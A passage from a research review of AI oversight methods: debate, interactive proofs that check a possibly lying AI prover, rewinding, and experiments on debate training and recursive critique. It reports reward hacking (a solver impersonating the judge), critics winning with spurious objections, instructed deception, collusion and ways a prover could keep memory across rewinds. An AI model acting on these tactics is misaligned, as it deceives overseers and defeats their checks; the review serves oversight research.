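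There is also little evidence that models can learn to play the game. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with one to eight billion parameters to debate questions about long texts. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, its prover hardly changed during training, and subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives and the training method, but don't think it refutes the theory. The results are weak evidence about stronger models, because the debates were shallow and the prover couldn't reliably split a claim. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator on correct answers to the subclaims, which a real overseer wouldn't have, and didn't test arguments with hidden flaws.

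## Checking a single AI without an opponent

Every form of debate needs a Bob who is able to refute Alice's lies and has an incentive to do so. Chen and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) argue that developers may not have one. Debate relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and when it isn't, neither model may have an incentive to be truthful. Guan and colleagues add that oversight matters most when developers don't know whether they can trust any model, which is also when they can't rely on Bob.

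The alternative is to question Alice alone, without trusting her. The impossibility results for random oracles rule this out for arbitrary computations that consult human judgement, so both groups restrict the computation. In their protocols, the verifier is a program and the person is the oracle, whose answers define what is correct. The aim is to ask the person very few questions.

### Tasks where one lie is not enough

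A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose Alice reads 10,000 customer complaints and has to say whether most of them are about late deliveries. A person would say that 4,000 are. Changing any 1,000 of the person's answers would still leave no majority, so the computation is 0.1-robust. To claim that most are about late deliveries, Alice has to misreport at least 1,001 complaints. If she writes down all her answers before the check, a person who reads 22 random complaints will catch her about 90% of the time.

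The task itself forces Alice to lie in many places, so the verifier doesn't need the kind of encoding that a PCP uses.

The definition needs more care when later questions depend on earlier answers, because one false answer may lead to hundreds of different follow-up questions. Chen and colleagues count only answers that are false for the question Alice actually asked, so if she answers all the follow-up questions truthfully, the original lie counts once. A robust computation therefore has to tolerate each lie and its consequences.

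Robustness also depends on the input. If 4,999 complaints were about late deliveries, two false answers could create a majority. Chen and colleagues require robustness on every input of a given length. A simple majority vote doesn't meet that requirement if near ties can occur. Guan and colleagues require robustness only for the input at hand, but the verifier may not know whether that input is close to a tie. The verifier can avoid this problem by accepting that most complaints are about late deliveries only if Alice proves that at least 60% are. If the true share is 50% or less, she needs at least 1,000 false answers. However, the verifier then can't confirm a true majority below 60%.

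### Questions fixed in advance

The first protocol of Chen and colleagues covers computations whose questions to the oracle depend only on the input, as with the complaints. It uses an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long list. The verifier catches lists that differ in many places from every acceptable list, but may accept one that is nearly acceptable.

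1. Alice runs the computation and compiles a list of all its questions to the oracle, with the answers.
2. She and the verifier run a proximity proof for the claim that this list leads to "yes". At the end, the verifier chooses which entries to read.
3. Alice sends those entries. The verifier puts each question to the oracle and compares the answers.
4. Alice proves that the computation really does ask those questions at those places.

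The last step doesn't involve the oracle, so an ordinary single-prover proof is enough. After steps 3 and 4, the entries match the true list, except with a small probability. The verifier has therefore in effect tested the true list, although Alice supplied the entries.

Suppose the right output is "no". Then the true list leads to "no", and so does every list close to it, because the computation is robust. Any list that leads to "yes" is therefore far from the true list, so the proximity proof almost certainly fails.

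### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Suppose a review has two rounds of questions, first about which of 10,000 studies are sound and then about the sound ones in more detail. The verifier needs the first-round answers to confirm that Alice asked the right follow-up questions, but there are too many for it to collect.

Working backwards from the final output fails, because the output can be robust even if the choice of follow-up questions isn't. This approach uses one proximity proof for the final output, a second for the follow-up questions given the first-round answers, and an ordinary proof for the first-round questions. The second proximity proof shows only that the follow-up questions come from some list close to the true list of first-round answers. Many lists are that close, and Alice can choose among them after she learns which entries the verifier will read.

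Chen and colleagues fix this with checksums. Before the verifier chooses anything, Alice sends a checksum, which is a short summary, of each round's list. Any two different lists close to the true one have different checksums. Each proximity proof then also covers the claim that the lists match their checksums.

For example, one can compute a three-bit checksum of seven yes/no answers by writing the position of each "yes" in binary and adding these numbers without carrying. If the true answers are "yes" at positions 1, 4 and 6, the checksum is 011. If Alice changes the answer at position 2, the checksum becomes 001, and if she changes the one at position 5, it becomes 110. The seven possible single changes all give different checksums, none of them 011, so the three bits commit her to one list among those that differ from the true one in at most one answer.

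Alice can still commit to a slightly false list, but she can no longer switch to another one later, and robustness handles the few false answers. Even unlimited computing power would not help her switch, because no two nearby lists share a checksum. The checksum has to be longer to cover more changes.

### What the protocols cost

In the table, n is the length of the input, ℓ is the number of questions the full computation asks the oracle, and D is the computation's depth, the length of its longest chain of dependent steps. The questions come in d rounds, each of which may depend on earlier ones. The entries omit constants, the length of each question, factors that depend on the desired security level, and all logarithmic factors except the log n in the last row.

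| Protocol | Verifier's time | Questions to the oracle | Rounds of messages | Sound against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed questions | εℓD + 1/ε + n | 1/ε | D | Any prover |
| Dependent questions, with checksums | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | d/ε | dD | Any prover |
| Dependent questions, with hashing | 1/ε + n | 1/ε | A constant number | Polynomial-time provers |
| Low-degree oracle | n | 1 | log n | Polynomial-time provers |

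The first two protocols save far more human judgement than computer time. With ε at 0.1, a million questions and a depth of 100, the term εℓD alone adds ten million to the computer time. The verifier could lower ε to 0.001, since a computation that tolerates errors in 10% of answers also tolerates errors in 0.1%. That would cut the term to 100,000, but the person would have to answer a hundred times as many questions.

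Hashing avoids this trade-off. Alice condenses her list into a short code using a hash tree, which later lets her reveal any entry and prove that it was in the list. She then proves that she knows a complete list that matches the code, follows the rules of the computation and leads to "yes". The verifier has her reveal 2/ε random entries, or 20 if ε is 0.1, and checks their answers with the oracle. If more than a fraction ε of the answers in the list are false, the probability that all the revealed entries pass is at most 1/e², or about 14%. But a prover powerful enough to find two lists with the same code could swap one for the other, so the guarantee covers only provers that run in polynomial time.

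The low-degree protocol doesn't need a robust computation. Alice commits to one polynomial that encodes her questions and another that encodes the oracle's answers. The verifier evaluates both at a random point and makes a single oracle query there. If any answer is wrong, the committed answers match the oracle's responses at very few points, so one query almost always detects the error. Chen and colleagues intend the protocol for databases, since any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial. People can't answer questions at random points of a polynomial, so the protocol doesn't suit human judgement.

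All four protocols assume that the verifier has a description of the computation and lacks only the resources to run it. Chen and colleagues leave open how to supervise tasks that nobody knows how to do, for which no such description exists.

### Rewinding the model

Hashing and checksums bind a prover that the verifier can't control. But a developer who runs Alice on their own machines can save a snapshot of her and restore it before each question. In October 2026, Guan and colleagues introduced rewindable interactive proofs, in which the verifier may save and restore the prover's state at any time. Cross-examination also relies on saved copies, but Bob chooses the questions.

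As with those copies, Alice's replies amount to a proof string written in advance, as long as the snapshot includes her random choices.

Isolated provers can also replace a fixed string, but using a second prover to enforce consistency is less efficient than rewinding. Suppose a verifier reads 20 entries of a proof and accepts a false claim at most a third of the time. If the second prover is used to check one randomly chosen answer from the first, the bound on the error rises to about 97% per run, while rewinding keeps it at one third.

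The protocol for robust computations works as follows:

1. Alice runs the whole computation and records the result of every step, including the oracle's answers. She encodes this record with an error-correcting code but doesn't send it.
2. The verifier reads a few entries of the encoding, restoring Alice each time, to check that it is close to the encoding of a valid record with the claimed output.
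3. The verifier picks random questions from the record, recovers them and their answers with Alice's help, and puts the same questions to the oracle.

Questions that depend on earlier answers cause no extra difficulty, because the record contains the whole computation and Alice fixes it before the verifier picks any questions. When ε is 0.1, 18 questions to the oracle are enough for one run. To produce a false output, Alice must give false answers to more than 10% of the questions, so a random sample of 18 misses them all with probability at most 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%. Errors in the other two parts of the protocol bring the total error probability to at most one third, even if Alice has unlimited computing power.

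After reading the description of the computation once, the verifier can check any number of inputs. Each check takes time roughly proportional to the length of the input and output plus 1/ε, however long the computation is. An honest Alice needs time proportional to the size of the computation, whereas the protocols of Chen and colleagues guarantee only that her time is polynomial.

### Nothing may survive a rewind

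The guarantee covers only provers that the verifier can fully restore. As in cross-examination, a file outside the snapshot would let Alice adapt her replies to earlier questions. She might also use a clock or a request counter to estimate how many questions came before.

The oracle could also serve as a memory for Alice. Guan and colleagues define it as a fixed function whose answers don't depend on earlier questions, but a person acting as the oracle would remember those questions. If Alice could send messages to that person, she could learn about questions from before the rewind.

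The theory also ignores the time it takes to save and restore a large model's state, even though the protocol restores that state before every question.

### Why not use cryptography?

The succinct non-interactive arguments (SNARGs) used on blockchains are already fast enough for practical use. Guan and colleagues argue against relying on them because off-the-shelf SNARGs don't handle computations that consult an oracle, and because their soundness depends on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard.

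AI has brought more scrutiny to such assumptions. Guan and colleagues cite three preprints from October 2026, all still under review. Two would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. One of these is from OpenAI, and in the other Anthropic's model Claude presents a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem the hypothesis concerns. The third preprint assumes these results are correct and derives a subexponential attack on the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, which underlies much everyday cryptography.

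Even if these results are correct, they don't give a polynomial-time attack, so they don't contradict the assumption behind the hashing protocol of Chen and colleagues. But the prover may be a more capable AI than any that has attacked these problems so far, and it would have a reason to hide a successful attack. A rewindable proof doesn't rely on an assumption of this kind.

Rewinding can also save computing time. Someone who attacks a SNARG can retry in private until the random choices favor them, so developers build in a large security margin. A rewound prover gets only one attempt, which the verifier sees, so the margin can be smaller. Guan and colleagues took Flock, a state-of-the-art SNARG, and replaced its cryptography with rewinding. For computations without an oracle, this made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster.

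### A test with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues also tested their protocol on images of handwritten digits, adapting the small experiment in the original debate paper. They trained a classifier to recognise a digit from six of its non-zero pixels, and it was correct for 59.4% of random selections. This classifier served as the oracle. The computation ran the classifier on many random selections from one image and output "yes" if it classified more than half of them as a given digit.

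They went through the test images in order and kept the first 50 for which a vote over 256 selections gave the right digit and tolerated errors in at least an eighth of the answers. They then increased the number of selections to as many as 2²⁶ (about 67 million), though a few images had too few distinct selections for the largest sizes. The median computation tolerated errors in 30% to 32% of the answers at every size. The table gives medians for four of the ten sizes, with times as multiples of the time needed to run the vote directly.

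| Oracle questions in the full vote | Verifier's questions | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| About 1 million | 76 | 3.97 | 64.8 |
| About 4 million | 76 | 1.17 | 60.9 |
| About 67 million | 80 | 0.12 | 58.8 |

The verifier asked about 76 questions whatever the size of the vote, with an error probability below one in a trillion. At the largest size, the direct vote needed 840,000 times as many. The verifier became faster than the direct vote at about seven million questions, while the prover's running time levelled off at about 60 times that of the direct vote. These timings put the protocol at a disadvantage, because the researchers had computed the classifier's answers in advance and the direct vote only had to look them up. With a slow or expensive oracle, the verifier would outperform the direct vote at a much smaller size.

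The results show the protocol's overhead when the prover is honest. The prover was also an ordinary program, so the test didn't involve restoring a large AI model or keeping it from storing notes elsewhere.

Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier didn't need a prover for this task, because it could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many selections itself. The protocol becomes useful when the computation does more with the answers than take a majority, or uses them to choose later questions, since the verifier then can't sample a later question without working through the earlier ones. Guan and colleagues didn't test the protocol on either kind of computation.

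### A law with one dangerous phrase

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes how Robert Moses gained enormous power through a few phrases in New York laws. The post uses the story to argue for debate, but the story is also a serious objection to robustness. If one of a bill's 2,000 clauses gives the drafter control of a public authority, a single false answer about that clause makes the bill look harmless.

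Chen and colleagues give two replies to this kind of worry. First, people make mistakes, so an output that depends on a handful of human answers isn't very meaningful anyway. Second, many tasks could be made robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

The first reply is weak here because the clause gives its drafter the same power however often reviewers misread it. Redundancy that only repeats each question doesn't help much either. With one judgement per clause, Alice needs one false answer in 2,000, or 0.05%. If five people judge each clause and the majority decides, she needs at most three false answers in 10,000, or 0.03%. Asking more people protects against their random mistakes, but Alice can still concentrate her false answers on one clause.

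Redundancy does work if each judgement is about the whole bill. Suppose 100 lawyers would each read all of it, and 90 would object. To claim that most would approve, Alice has to misreport at least 41 of them, and asking ten at random would expose her more than 99% of the time. But each of the ten has to read the whole bill, which the protocol was meant to avoid. Their answers would also reveal the majority view without Alice's help. And if most lawyers would miss the phrase, as the legislators did, the majority would be wrong too.

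Robustness is hard to assume in the examples that motivate the two papers, because a small part of the text can change the answer. Chen and colleagues begin with a contract in which every passage has to be correct. Guan and colleagues describe a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records to decide which laws the company has broken, where a single page might prove a violation. Robustness is more plausible for questions about averages or broad patterns, such as what most complaints are about. Chen and colleagues leave it to future work to determine which real oversight tasks are robust and to define redundancy precisely.

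### A person who questions one model

In these protocols, a program does the checking and the person only answers questions. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead makes the person the verifier, who questions a language model directly and may make mistakes.

The main example is a conference organiser who wants to know whether a schedule has any conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists every requirement, such as that two sessions with the same speaker don't overlap. In each round, the organiser picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant records, and compares them with the originals. If any check fails, the organiser rejects the schedule. Each passed check raises a score by an amount that depends on how likely the check was to expose a conflict and how reliably the organiser carries it out. The organiser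 accepts the schedule once the score reaches a threshold.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this limits the chance of ever accepting a false claim to a level chosen in advance, such as 5%, whatever the model says. The organiser can also follow up on suspicious answers, as long as each round has a known chance of being a random check. The guarantee requires that the organiser's reliability not fall below a minimum level, even if the model presents its evidence in a confusing way.

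Random checking is inefficient for a long list. With 100 requirements, one conflict and an organiser who carries out 90% of checks correctly, each check has only a 0.9% chance of exposing the conflict, so the organiser needs 332 passed checks to reach the 5% level. Going through the full list twice would take 200 checks and miss the conflict about 1% of the time, if the organiser's mistakes are independent. Extra checks also make the organiser more likely to reject a good schedule by finding a conflict that isn't there.

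The method works better when one error shows up in many possible checks. To test whether AB = C for matrices A, B and C, a person can multiply both sides by a random column of zeros and ones. If C is wrong, the results differ at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that five such checks would accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time, compared with 6.2% for a person who multiplies the matrices in full with the same effort. These figures depend on assumed rates of human error, which nobody has measured for this task.

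Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations with a second language model in place of the person. They told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6.1% of them. When they also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 9.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. In a separate test on harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where Sonnet was not told to deceive, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers without a change and 25% of its correct ones. Haiku chose its own challenges in all of these tests, and no challenge had a known probability of exposing an error.

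## Experiments with trained debaters and evaluators

The guarantees for debate and related protocols depend on how the participants behave. Depending on the protocol, someone must find the flaw in a false argument, the judge must rule correctly, a debater's answers must stay fixed, or errors must be spread widely enough for random checks to find one. Experiments can show how far real systems meet these conditions.

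### A fixed judge and a few pixels

In the original debate paper, Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment with handwritten digits. They showed an image to two programs but not to the judge. One program had to argue for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. After naming their digits, the programs took turns revealing one non-blank pixel at a time, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits fitted the revealed pixels better.

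The judge was a classifier the researchers had trained in advance on randomly chosen pixels. By itself, it recognised 59.4% of images from six random pixels and 48.2% from four. With debate, it was right 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

These gains are partly due to an easier choice, since the judge picked from ten digits without debate and from two with it. In another version, the liar did not name a digit, the judge considered all ten, and the liar won if the judge picked any wrong digit.

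| Pixels | Random pixels | Debate, liar names no digit | Debate, liar names a digit first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Comparing the last two columns tests the assumption that answers stay fixed. In both versions, the liar needs some wrong digit to outscore the right one at the end. The only difference is whether the liar has to choose that digit at the start. Cross-examination and rewinding rely on the same kind of commitment, but the rewinding experiment could not test it because its prover was honest.

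Because the judge was a fixed classifier, the debaters could consult it freely and approximate the optimal play that the PSPACE theorem assumes. They searched through 10,000 possible continuations before each move. The liar still won 11% of debates that revealed six pixels of an image, mostly by passing digits off as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because the rules prevented the honest debater from revealing a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

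The experiment could not show whether training makes debaters honest, because the researchers decided who would lie and the debaters did not learn. The judge also saw only real pixels, so rhetoric could not sway it. A judge who reads arguments may believe a false claim stated confidently.

### Training against a judge that makes mistakes

Language models later made it possible to train debaters on written arguments. Earlier training work had failed to make judges significantly more accurate, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a gain in accuracy. Experiments in 2026 tested instead whether the debaters' own answers improve.

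*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compares its results with those of Wells and colleagues, who trained a Qwen model to solve maths problems and criticise solutions in front of a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Researchers call this judge hacking, where a model exploits the judge's mistakes to earn reward, and it violates the assumption that the judge rules correctly.

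The solver can improve even while the judge gets worse, because training depends on which of the solver's solutions earn more reward. A judge that rejects far too many correct solutions still trains the solver toward correct ones if it rejects wrong solutions at a higher rate.

Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of the easier problems, which they think is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). Kenton's team at Google DeepMind used harder competition problems and a more capable model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. They trained this model to play both Alice, who solves a problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and judged eight times whether Alice's final answer was right. If six of the eight verdicts favoured Alice, she got 0.75 points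 and Bob got 0.25.

On problems outside the training set, Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and at 72.6% when the judge assessed her solutions without Bob. When the researchers rewarded her for matching the correct answers, it peaked at 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge-only result and the correct-answer result.

A larger difference appeared later in training. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training she did so about 90% of the time. With Bob, her accuracy levelled off near its peak. This matters because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

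However, the researchers had to limit the length of Bob's critiques, because in preliminary runs without a word limit they grew much longer and Bob won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say in a post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that Alice's accuracy collapsed in such runs. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they may also keep Bob from explaining a subtle flaw.

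Even with a limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters to insist that Alice had made a catastrophic mistake. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that Bob may lie, because they keep only Alice's first answer after training.

The judge has to do more in this experiment than in the debates that the theorem covers. In those debates, a false objection fails because the judge checks the disputed step. Here the debate never narrows to one step, and the judge has to decide whether the final answer is right. If it spots a flaw in Alice's reasoning, it may have to solve the problem itself.

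A weaker judge gained more from a longer debate. When the researchers switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, its accuracy fell least if Alice could also reply to Bob and most if it saw only her solution.

Kenton and colleagues also used the correct answers to train Bob, first to classify Alice's solutions and then to convince the judge of the truth. He learned to classify the solutions accurately but made slow progress at convincing the judge. An honest debater may therefore know that an answer is wrong and still lose the debate.

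### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested both assumptions without training. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming and logic puzzles. One model solved a problem, and a critic could agree or disagree. They compared this with consultancy, in which the solver defends its answer without a critic.

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong answers.

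In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better and the judge checked less. For example, when OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but in 16% to 31% with one. Because the two conditions were either both present or both absent in all five pairings, the results cannot show which matters more.

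It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then favouring the ones that did best with the judge. On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding an ordinary critic fixed this, and selecting the strongest critiques did not significantly improve the results further. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a critic without learning was no better than no critic.

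One possible reason is that Arcadia Alignment's method never changes the model, so a solver that discovers on one problem that impersonating the judge works cannot carry the trick over to other problems. The group's main experiment also covered only 28 problems, and the group does not consider the question settled.

### Criticising the criticism

Training for mathematical proofs has added another layer of review. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, they rewarded the verifier for matching experts' scores, so it could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the problems it listed.

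They then trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of such reviews. It checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. After the researchers added its rating to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the reviews, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate. Because the verifier was trained to raise this same rating, part of the increase may not reflect better reviews.

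Li and colleagues call this a debate-like protocol. It is closer to recursive reward modeling in one respect, because the verifier is rewarded for reviewing the proof accurately, not for defeating the prover. Leike and colleagues had proposed much the same arrangement for research papers.

In the last two rounds of training, the models replaced human graders entirely:

1. The verifier reviews each proof several times.
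2. The meta-verifier checks every review that reports a problem.
3. If enough of the harshest reviews hold up, the proof gets their score.
4. If no reported problem holds up, the proof counts as correct.
5. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts.

The fourth step assumes that someone would have found a flaw if there were one. The final system also searches for proofs that pass 64 reviews. If each review independently had a 5% chance of finding a flaw, all 64 would miss it about 4% of the time. If the chance were 0.1%, as with one false leaf among 1,024, they would all miss it about 94% of the time. Copies of one verifier may also miss the same flaws, in which case extra reviews add little.

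The method works well on competition problems. Experts judged that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition. These results are good evidence that the reviews find ordinary mistakes, but the model that wrote the proofs was not trying to hide a flaw that no reviewer could find.

### Errors that pass up the tree

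Wen, Lou and colleagues come closest to measuring how errors pass through layers of review. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), each critic sees two answers or critiques from the level below, and everything beneath them, then gives its own answer. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 14B was right on questions it had sometimes answered correctly, but less than 70% of the time.

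| The two inputs | Critique | Critique of critiques | Third level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 98.4% | 97.1% | 98.9% |
| One right, one wrong | 55.5% | 55.7% | 52.3% |
| Both wrong | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

When both inputs were wrong, the next level almost never corrected them. When they disagreed, the critic did little better than choosing one at random. An error that two copies of a model share would therefore usually reach the top level.

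In an experiment with questions from a Chinese maths exam, 32 annotators worked at different levels, and their accuracy rose from 66.3% for direct answers to 82.5%, 90.6% and 93.8% over three levels of critique. A majority vote among seven direct answers, which takes about the same effort as the third level, was right 85.9% of the time. But when people reviewed answers and critiques written by AI, adding the third level slightly lowered their accuracy in three of four tests. Nobody in these experiments was trying to deceive the next reviewer.

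Results are less encouraging when each person sees only a small part of an argument, as in amplification. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw one step. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied so widely that the combined verdict was unreliable.

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) reports that a model judging several steps together may accept a step because it follows from an earlier one that is wrong. The paper proposes checking each step using only claims that have already passed, which was especially effective on long chains.

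Guan and Hou also blame unreliable judging at the leaves for their small models' failure to learn prover-estimator debate. They had larger language models judge the leaves by majority vote, but the resulting rewards were only weakly related to correctness. The noise made it harder for the estimator to learn, which gave the prover less to learn from.

A literature search found no experiment that measures how often random audits catch errors in a recursive tree. The nearest match is a random audit of ordinary documents, described in *PaperAnchor* (2026). The audit sampled 300 of the 1,192 numbers that AI writers had added or changed in 40 paper drafts. Two Claude models recomputed each sampled number from the raw data. They agreed that 13 (about 4%) were wrong and disagreed about nine more. A human checker accepted six of those 13, so the local checks were not reliable either.

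As with argument trees, such a sample is better evidence about the average error rate than about any single paper. Each draft had about 30 such numbers. If one of the 30 is wrong, an auditor who checks ten at random misses it two-thirds of the time.

### Cheats that nobody tried

Unlike a soundness proof, which covers every strategy a cheating prover could use, an experiment covers only the strategies that someone tried or that training happened to find. Zhang and colleagues tried two sets of instructions telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to 198 questions. Even if the weaker model had rejected all 198 wrong answers, this would only have shown, with 95% confidence, that the same instructions get a wrong answer accepted less than about 1.5% of the time on similar questions, and a third set of instructions might work much better.

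Training explores more strategies than a researcher would by writing instructions. For example, Alice impersonated the judge without being told to. But training reveals only the strategies it reaches, and exploration hacking could keep others hidden.

Kenton and colleagues also instructed Alice to give wrong answers, but Alice soon learned in training to ignore the instruction because correct answers earned more reward. They call this a relatively mild test and leave tests of learned misalignment to future work. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that already misaligned models could easily collude, so they propose starting debate training before models become misaligned.

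None of these training experiments tested arguments built to hide a flaw from both debaters. The main evidence that such arguments arise in practice still comes from physics debates between people in 2020.

Experiments are more decisive when cheating succeeds than when it fails. Bob's unlimited critiques were enough to show that this judge could not be trusted to rule correctly. The theorem doesn't change that, because it is about judges who can be trusted to do so.
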